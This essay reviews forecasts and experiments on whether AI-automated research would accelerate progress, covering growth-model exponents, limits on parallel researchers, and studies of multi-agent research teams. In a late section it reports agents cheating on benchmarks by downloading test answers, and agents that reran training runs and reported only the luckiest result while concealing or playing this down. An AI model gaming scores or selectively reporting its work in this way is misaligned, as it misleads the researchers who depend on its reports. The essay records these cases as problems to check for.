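The economic estimates also combine thousands of separate projects. As research grew between 1930 and 2015, many of the additional researchers started projects in new fields, much as Gustafson's engineers used larger computers to run bigger problems. The economy can therefore have a high λ even if every project contains a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

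*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on this kind of averaging. It accepts that some experiments must run one after another, and that fields such as drug development would speed up less. But it argues that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for no progress in medicine or high-energy physics. If so, the world could make a century of progress in a decade even if a particular paradigm matured no sooner.

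The image-recognition data are closer to the subject, but they cover 2012 to 2022, when AlexNet had already given the field a shared method and standard tests, and people could specialise. Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm suggests that λ would be lower before that point, but none of these studies estimates it for that earlier period. Davidson and Houlden don't model paradigm shifts. They think AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major paradigm shift.

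*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises forecasts of such an explosion for relying on weak data and badly specified models. It still finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns to software research are increasing.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three companies using intuition rather than historical data. All three have the same total amount of computation, so the company with the least time has the most chips.

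| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A few of the best, and many ordinary recruits | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent AI systems that think fifty times as fast as people for one year. Each step to the right in the table multiplies working time by about fifty. The first step also multiplies the staff by five, and the second multiplies it by fifty. Greenblatt and Lifland made the second increase ten times as large to allow for crowding. They treat the exponent as 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, which gives

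5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

So adding staff matters about equally in both steps. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of progress, which is a gain of at least tenfold. The second step should then also bring at least a tenfold gain, and their best guess is twentyfold.

If the staff contribute a factor of 3.2 to the twentyfold gain, speed and quality must contribute the remaining factor of about 6. Davidson and Houlden's exponents give a similar answer, with a factor of 3.2 for the copies, 7.1 for their speed and 23 overall, before any improvement in quality. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both calculations rest on guessed exponents, and Davidson and Houlden drew on the earlier essay and on comments from both its authors.

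The comparison works only if increasing research labour has roughly the opposite effect to reducing it. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why it might not. One is that people need time to get started, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Readers who worry about this can give SlowCorp two weeks instead. Fifty uninterrupted years might also be worth more than fifty separate ones, but Greenblatt and Lifland expect the short week to weaken the comparison more.

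Changes in researcher quality may also have lopsided effects. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to their level. If a few excellent researchers produce most of the progress, losing them slows it more than adding thousands like them speeds it up.

Another possible asymmetry is that NormalCorp has presumably balanced its spending on staff and chips, so a large cut to either could slow it more than an equally large increase would speed it up. Similarly, a farm with a hundred times less water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without either labour or chips becoming useless. One commenter objected that progress may be limited by the number of experiments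 near the size of the largest models, which didn't grow in the same way.

Greenblatt and Lifland give a general reply to such worries by imagining aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To these aliens, the step to a company like NormalCorp would look as speculative as the step to AutomatedCorp looks to us. Anyone who thinks the gains stop at the human level therefore needs a specific reason, they argue.

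But taken literally, the essay's comparison gives AutomatedCorp an advantage in serial depth, because it could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. A real company with fast AI researchers would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the training can be split across that many. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this advantage, along with any trouble SlowCorp might have dividing its own work. Their comparison therefore addresses the value of faster thinking and can't show how long experiments would delay the research.

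### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell builds a limit on the number of useful researchers into the formula itself. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Research inputs are the researchers and their equipment. Parallelization technology is whatever lets people or AI systems divide, carry out and coordinate work, and combine the results. One of Trammell's examples is Anthropic's agent teams, software that coordinates many AI agents on one project.

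Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If he is right, historical data can't reveal where the ceiling is, because research has rarely reached it. A company that suddenly has millions of AI researchers could run into it at once. What happens next depends on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling:

1. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it makes no difference, and the usual forecast holds.

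2. If it rises more slowly than the supply but still fast enough, progress still runs away, only later.

3. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In Forethought's example of the company that writes papers, suppose the ceiling starts at the number of AI systems the company already has and rises each time efficiency doubles.

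| Rise in the ceiling per doubling | First three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Growth without limit within 8 months |
| 1.75 times | 2, 1.7 and 1.5 months | Growth without limit within 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2 and 2 months | A doubling every two months, with no acceleration |

If the ceiling rose by less than 1.5 times, each doubling would take longer than the last. Small differences in how fast coordination improves can therefore determine whether there is runaway progress, even though the number of AI systems the chips can run doubles each time in every case.

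Trammell expects that automating research will probably still produce an explosion in technology generally, and he does not conclude that a ceiling will prevent or even delay one. He also notes that the ceiling applies only to the number of researchers. AI systems could develop better research judgement much faster than people do, and unlike human employees, they presumably won't leave a leading laboratory to start a competitor. But in his model, a high r is no longer enough to predict an explosion. There is still no explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, but if they have improved faster, the outcome depends on the ceiling.

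Tom Davidson has criticised the model. One reader who agrees with some of the criticism thinks it applies to using the model to predict when AI will reach a certain level, not to what would happen after that. This fits Trammell's own account. While researchers are still scarce, a limit on how many can be useful has little effect on when AI can replace them.

How much the ceiling matters afterwards also depends on λ, the exponent for copies. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can use only 10,000. If λ is 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, using all million would make progress only about four times as fast. If λ is 0.75, progress would be about 32 times as fast. People who expect strongly diminishing returns to copies therefore have less reason to worry about a ceiling.

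Trammell's model still treats progress as a single quantity that grows continuously. In the more specific case of a paradigm that requires a long chain of steps, the ceiling is probably low until someone finds the next concept and much higher afterwards. An average ceiling for the whole field would not show which stages delay progress.

### Converting better researchers into copies

When AI software improves, a company can run more copies, run them faster or make each one better. Simple growth models need to combine these gains into one number. Davidson and Houlden do this by measuring every improvement in equivalent copies. If a better model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. They acknowledge that the conversion requires speculative assumptions.

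The conversion from better models to extra copies has a large effect on their forecast. They start from Epoch AI's r of 1.4 for image recognition, which counts only gains in training efficiency. A company can use a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model, and they have to decide how many doublings in the number of copies that improvement is worth. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They choose 2, which raises r to 2.8. Several other adjustments, some upward and some downward, reduce it to 1.2.

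If the other adjustments stay in proportion, a conversion rate of 1 gives a final r of 0.6, a rate of 1.7 gives about 1.0, and a rate of 2.5 gives about 1.5. Whether progress accelerates in their central case therefore depends on how many copies a better researcher is worth. The lower of the two values their evidence suggests, 1.7, puts r almost exactly at 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The number of copies needed to make up for lower quality can also be extremely large. Davidson and Houlden compare their own estimates with those in *AI 2027*, which forecasts a fivefold speedup from AI systems that match the best human programmers but may lag in research judgement, and a 417-fold speedup from systems that match the best human researchers. At an exponent of 0.3, a company would need about 2.5 million times as many copies of the weaker systems to get the larger speedup.

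Under a ceiling like Trammell's, additional copies eventually add nothing, so no number of them is equivalent to a better researcher. Treating an improvement in researchers as equivalent to some number of extra copies is reasonable when the improvement is small and the field can absorb more people. In a field stuck on a missing concept, however, this could equate a real gain in judgement with extra copies that would have achieved nothing.

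Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as chips, might give a company 1,000 times as many copies of its AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times human speed. A long chain of reasoning would benefit mainly from the faster thinking and better judgement, not from the extra copies.

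*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates quality from quantity. In this model, efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Capability never quite reaches 100%, so people always have to do some of the work. The model doesn't convert greater skill into a number of extra copies, but it counts two copies at normal speed and one copy at double speed as the same gain in efficiency. It therefore leaves out the distinction between more copies and faster copies, which is the one that matters most when each step depends on the one before.

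### A measured speedup

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate provides a rough check on these forecasts.

The forecasts are about software progress, but METR's figure covers AI progress from all sources. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributes half of AI progress and computing power the other half. If computing power contributed as much as before, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 becomes 2.0 to 4.6 for software progress.

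METR's estimate is near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32, and far below the twentyfold gain that Greenblatt and Lifland expect. But both forecasts are for companies that have automated all their research and have an enormous number of fast AI researchers, while METR's figure comes from an earlier stage. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a version in which the speedup grows gradually before full automation, and a factor of 2.8 would fit that version well. The estimate therefore doesn't confirm either forecast, but it gives little reason to reject them.

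Nor can it separate copies from speed. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, each of these changes would make software progress about 2.8 times as fast:

| Number of researchers | Speed of each researcher | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 31 times as many | Unchanged | 31^0.3 ≈ 2.8 |
| Unchanged | 7.8 times as fast | 7.8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 |
| 5 times as many | 3 times as fast | 5^0.3 × 3^0.5 ≈ 2.8 |

The number of copies needed to produce this speedup depends on λ. Better choices of experiments could produce the same speedup without any change in the number or speed of AI researchers. A company that had reached Trammell's ceiling, so that additional copies did nothing, could also show a speedup of this size if its AI researchers were getting faster or better.

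Of the changes in the table, the increase in speed would shorten a chain of dependent steps the most. Telling the cases apart would require varying the number of AI researchers while keeping their speed and quality the same. Trammell proposes a similar experiment.

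## What experiments with many research agents have found

Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that experiments are now the best way to advance the debate over rapid AI progress. To measure the value of extra agents, researchers have to change their number while keeping their speed and ability the same. A few experiments since late 2025 have come close to this, with between one and a hundred agents. In most experiments so far, the agents have tried to raise a score that a computer can calculate, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed.

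### One worker or eight

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran groups of one to eight AI agents on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. Each agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and had its own graphics chip. A central program kept every solution found so far. Whenever an agent became free, the program gave it a good earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine. Agents never waited for one another, and each could build on any agent's solutions.

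The researchers also tested eight independent workers that each started from scratch after every solution, and kept the best result. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that each setup would have beaten.

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, building on its own results | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight independent workers | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
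| Four workers sharing results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers sharing results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The independent workers led the single worker by 13 points after three hours, but by less than two points after 72 hours. By then, making more attempts from scratch had almost stopped helping them, while the single worker was still improving. The eight workers that shared results did much better than either. But the independent workers couldn't build on their own earlier solutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of sharing from the value of building on earlier work. Eight independent workers that each kept improving their own solutions might have come closer to the eight that shared.

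One competition, on predicting the magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, shows why building on earlier work matters. A worker gave its model a second quantity to predict, and the score fell. The next attempt started from that failure. The worker saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, so it trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. Later attempts combined this approach with a technique from a much weaker solution, developed in a separate line of work, and reached silver and then gold.

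Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the score P that N workers reach after t hours:

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57.4 for one worker after 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8. Adding time or workers brings diminishing returns, so the best use of a fixed number of chip-hours balances the two. The table applies the formula to 72 chip-hours.

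| Workers | Hours each | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 68.4 |
| 72 | 1 | 58.1 |

When the chip-hours double, the best way to use them is to have about 1.4 times as many workers, each running about 1.4 times as long. By this formula, a million workers would be the best choice only if each could run for about 210 years. Extrapolating from eight workers to a million is unreliable, but even in this favourable setting, a larger group is the best use of the chips only if it has more time to run.

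Eight workers can also be more than eight times as fast as one. By the formula, they match what one worker achieves in 24 hours in 2.4 hours, about ten times as fast, and what it achieves in 72 hours in 4.3 hours, about 17 times as fast. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a group explores more widely, so it is less likely to get stuck improving a mediocre solution. A growth model with a λ below 1 can't produce such a result, because in it eight times as many researchers are always less than eight times as fast.

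The formula can't show whether parallelization has a ceiling, though, because the researchers chose a form in which the score approaches 100 as workers are added, however little time they have. By the formula, a million workers would match one worker's 72 hours in 19 minutes, but training a single model for some of these competitions takes hours. After 72 hours, eight workers did no better than four, where the formula predicts a gain of 3.6 points. This may hint at a ceiling, but each measurement has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the lack of improvement could easily be chance.

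A better model greatly reduced the time needed. Eight workers using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7 after three hours, about the same as eight using Gemini 3.0 Pro after 24. Reliable scoring mattered even more. When eight workers scored their own solutions, instead of having a separate program test them on hidden data, they reached only 56.3 after 72 hours, which was worse than one worker with reliable scoring. Bugs and lucky splits of the data made some poor solutions look good, and later workers built on them.

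One weakness of the experiment is that Gemini may have been trained on winning Kaggle solutions, many of which are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search may simply give Gemini more chances to reproduce one. Researchers working on a new paradigm would have no such solutions to draw on.

### Small teams and large ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips and rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check it. Each agent ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. The researchers compared 100 lone agents with ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, and kept the best result from each setup.

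The teams beat the lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best result was 27% better on average. They gained most on the mathematical proof, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The single team also did worse on each of the four with 100 members than with 64.

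Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose that B agents form teams of k, and that team scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score is then about

μ + σ · √(2 ln(B/k))

Lone agents provide the most attempts to choose from, but their average score is low. One large team can have a high average, but it provides only one attempt. Small teams average higher than lone agents and still provide several attempts. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, for instance, lone agents averaged 52.1 and teams of ten averaged 79.0.

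If the scores of teams and lone agents have equal standard deviations, splitting 200 agents into teams of ten is worthwhile when it raises the average score by at least 0.88 standard deviations. With a million agents, a rise of about half a standard deviation would be enough, because the 900,000 attempts lost by grouping would have added so little. Teams of ten raised the average by at least half a standard deviation on all 12 tasks, so under this model a laboratory with a million copies should probably organise them into groups rather than let each work alone.

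Large teams seem to agree too quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. But the evidence on large teams is limited. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and in the largest teams the forum's index left out older posts that an agent had already read. They also had only 10 or 11 teams of ten per task, so each "best of ten teams" result depends heavily on one exceptional run.

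Teams did worse with a manager than on the forum. The manager was an agent that assigned all the work, and the other agents could share findings only through it. On a groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The other agents had to wait for the manager, so each step in coordinating the work depended on the one before it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a coordinator can also help. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. The coordinator also checked the other agents' work, which greatly reduced the spread of mistakes. Wang's agents may have needed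 this checking less because a program scored every attempt.

On a planning task in a game, where each step limits the next, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Amdahl's law implies that extra workers can't speed up serial work, but not that they will make the results worse. The teams did worse because their agents shared a fixed computation budget, so each agent had less for its own reasoning and had to use some of it on messages. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would face the same problem if it used them to run more copies of an AI researcher on a serial task.

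Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of attempts. This threshold is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results. The AI models they tested are also about a year old now.

Sharing findings doesn't always help either. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write faster programs for graphics chips, first independently, then with shared findings, and then with both shared findings and specialised roles. With GPT-6 Astra, sharing alone produced faster programs than independent work on all four tasks. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it produced a faster program on one task and slower ones on two, and no setup solved the fourth. Adding roles produced the fastest program in all seven cases where the agents succeeded, cutting running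 time by up to 27.5% compared with the independent agents' programs. *AREAL-RSI* doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the pattern fits Trammell's argument that copies are more useful when they differ.

Results from the same paper can be used to compare adding agents with improving them. The table shows how many times faster the programs became on average across seven tasks. Each agent had one hour, so the teams used more computation in total.

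| Model | Standard Codex agent | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.28 | 8.59 |

Working as a team increased the speedup by about a third with either model. Switching from Luna to Astra made the speedup 3.6 times as large.

### Agents that stop making progress

Serial speed is valuable only if an agent can use the extra time it provides, and Wang's agents mostly could not. On the network task, doubling their session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours each used the same 12 agent-hours in total and gained 5.4 points. Running such an agent at twice the speed would therefore bring it to about the same score sooner but would hardly improve the score. Wang and colleagues varied the session length on only this task.

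*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated why agents stall. It compared a single agent, four separate agents and a team of four that could see one another's solutions. All three used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the same total budget on each task. Three times per run, the team also discarded all its notes, conversations and old solutions, and every member restarted from the best solution so far. The table shows the average result of three runs.

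| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Optimization problem (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

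Four separate agents beat one on three of the four tasks, even though each had only a quarter of the budget. They did no better than one agent on the fourth task, which is the closest to AI research.

The agents became more cautious as their history grew. On the programming contest, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and the agents did about a quarter as much reasoning per attempt. To test whether restarting helped, Tan and colleagues took runs that had already stalled on this task and continued them with and without a restart. Over the next 30 attempts per agent, a team that kept its history improved by 1.4%, while one that restarted improved by 9.2%. A single agent improved by 1.6% without a restart and 4.5% with one. The results varied a lot between runs. Restarting also cost little more than half as much, because the agents had less history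 to reread.

Although a restarted agent isn't a new generation of researchers in Soares's sense, restarting can remove the bad habits the agent acquired during the project. AI laboratories could therefore replace a stalled research group in seconds, whereas a human field may have to wait years for newcomers. However, later restarts generally helped less than the first. On the programming contest, successive restarts produced gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%.

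The team searched in parallel within each round, but the rounds ran one after another because each started from the best result of the previous one. Wang's ten teams never exchanged results. Neither experiment tested a combination of the two designs, in which a laboratory could run many small teams, choose the best solutions and start all the teams again from those.

Some newer models gain more from extra time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. One version counts training steps instead of minutes, and entrants mainly change the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's weights during training. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at this version by 18 AI models, each with eight H200 chips. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5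 had cut the number of steps to 3,010 after 24 hours and to 2,726 after 8.7 days. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3,160 steps to 3,042 in 6.1 days.

These figures are each model's best result, so part of the gain may be due to luck. But Fable 5 improved more than twice as much after the first day as GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's ability to work through a long chain of steps seems to depend heavily on the model, so Wang's result for a small model may be weak evidence about the best models.

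### Research without a ready-made score

In all these experiments, someone other than the agents had chosen the problem and the way to measure success. The tasks also came from established fields, where the agents could draw on known techniques. Developing a paradigm includes deciding which problems to work on and which results count as progress.

A good score can be misleading. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried their system on 20 recent research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found that five of the 11 solutions had an unfair advantage. In one case, the system had downloaded the test answers. The other six were legitimate but mostly combined known techniques, such as averaging the predictions of several models. A larger group of agents would try more ideas but would probably also find more ways to cheat, so its results would need better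 checking.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test that requires a new idea. They asked agents to invent a method of post-training, the stage in which a language model improves after its initial training on text. They compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO had come out too recently for the agents to know about it. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access.

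GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the older methods, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. Owen and Bye lowered this figure from 35% because Sol's method also slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its report. Sol didn't mention its repeats. This problem gets worse with more copies of an agent, because the luckiest of a million runs looks much better than the luckiest of a hundred. A laboratory would have to test the best result again to find out whether it was a real improvement.

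Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but they didn't fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. A human researcher had developed the method through a series of experiments, so an agent that has the right idea can still discard it by stopping too early. More copies of an agent could help because some might persist, but only if the copies differ in when they give up.

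Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that had no fixed score. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

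The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. An AI reviewer pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results.

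Neither agent spent half of its budget for running the model, and both stopped hours before their time ran out, so more time or faster thinking would have helped them little. More copies might have helped if a few had made better choices, and the AI reviewer might have recognised those. But three attempts at two questions are too few to show how much such attempts vary. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues published much of the material so that others could judge it.

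In both tests, the agents were weakest at judging which ideas to pursue and for how long. Neither test varied the number of agents, so they provide no direct evidence on what a large group could do. But they suggest that the gains from parallel work on scored tasks may not carry over to research where someone must first decide what counts as a good result.

### Two experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun

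Trammell has proposed giving larger and larger groups of agents a clearly defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would locate the parallelization ceiling, the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination software and measure how quickly better tools raise the ceiling, which is the unknown quantity in his growth model.

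The experiment has to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of improvements getting harder to find. If a group of 100 agents makes less than ten times the progress of a group of ten, the larger group may be duplicating work, or it may have used up the easy ideas. Starting all groups from the same record and comparing how long they take to reach the same later record would avoid much of this problem.

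The speedrun suits the purpose because people have worked on it for years and some of the results matter outside it. For example, developers of large models have adopted the Muon optimizer, which came out of the contest (METR, 2026). In a later note, METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. AI agents have also made progress on the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, two agents ran about 10,000 trials over two weeks and cut the record for the version that counts steps from 2,990 to 2,930.

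No published experiment appears to have varied the number of agents on the speedrun in the way Trammell suggests. Prime Intellect compared models. Tan's comparison of one agent with four on a similar task comes closest, but it fixed the total budget instead of the time, and four agents are too few to show a limit for large groups. The AIRA2 experiment had the right design, testing several group sizes and lengths of time, but it used Kaggle competitions and stopped at eight workers.

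Trammell also proposes looking back at the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT and testing whether each would have worked without the others. If they work separately, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if one helps only when another is already in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten entries in the speedrun's history, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Several of the nine changes look independent. For example, entrants could have upgraded to a newer version of the underlying software or stored numbers in a shorter format at almost any point. Others clearly depend on an earlier change, since somebody had to introduce Muon before anyone could improve it or divide its work among several chips. The longest chain of dependent changes might have two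 or three of the nine, but we can't tell from the descriptions alone whether an apparently separate change would have worked earlier.

Suppose training takes 18 minutes without improvements A and B, 15 with A alone, 18 with B alone and 10 with both. B saves no time without A, so researchers who tested it before anyone had found A would discard it. A million researchers who each tested one change to the original program would miss B's value, though they could find it by testing pairs of changes.

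Estimates of the combined speedup from changes A and B can be too low or too high, depending on how researchers measure each change. Adding each one separately to the original program gives speedups of 1.2 for A and 1 for B, which would predict a combined speedup of 1.2. The actual speedup is 1.8, and the difference shows that the changes depend on each other. Removing each one separately from the finished program suggests that A contributes a factor of 1.8 and B a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these predicts a speedup of 2.7, which is too high.

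The best existing evidence is ambiguous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a combined gain of 7.9 times, well short of the 21.7 times predicted from the separate gains. The shortfall could mean that the improvements overlap. But the paper measured many of the gains by removing components from a finished transformer, so the shortfall could also mean that some components need others to work. Only overlap would suggest that people could have found the improvements in parallel.

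Testing every combination would settle this for the early NanoGPT records. Nine changes give 512 combinations, although a few make no sense, such as an improved Muon without Muon. If each run took 45 minutes, as the original program did, one machine with eight chips could finish them all in 16 days. Some combinations would take longer, and researchers would need to repeat runs with close results. But the runs don't depend on each other, so 512 such machines could produce the first set of results in about an hour.
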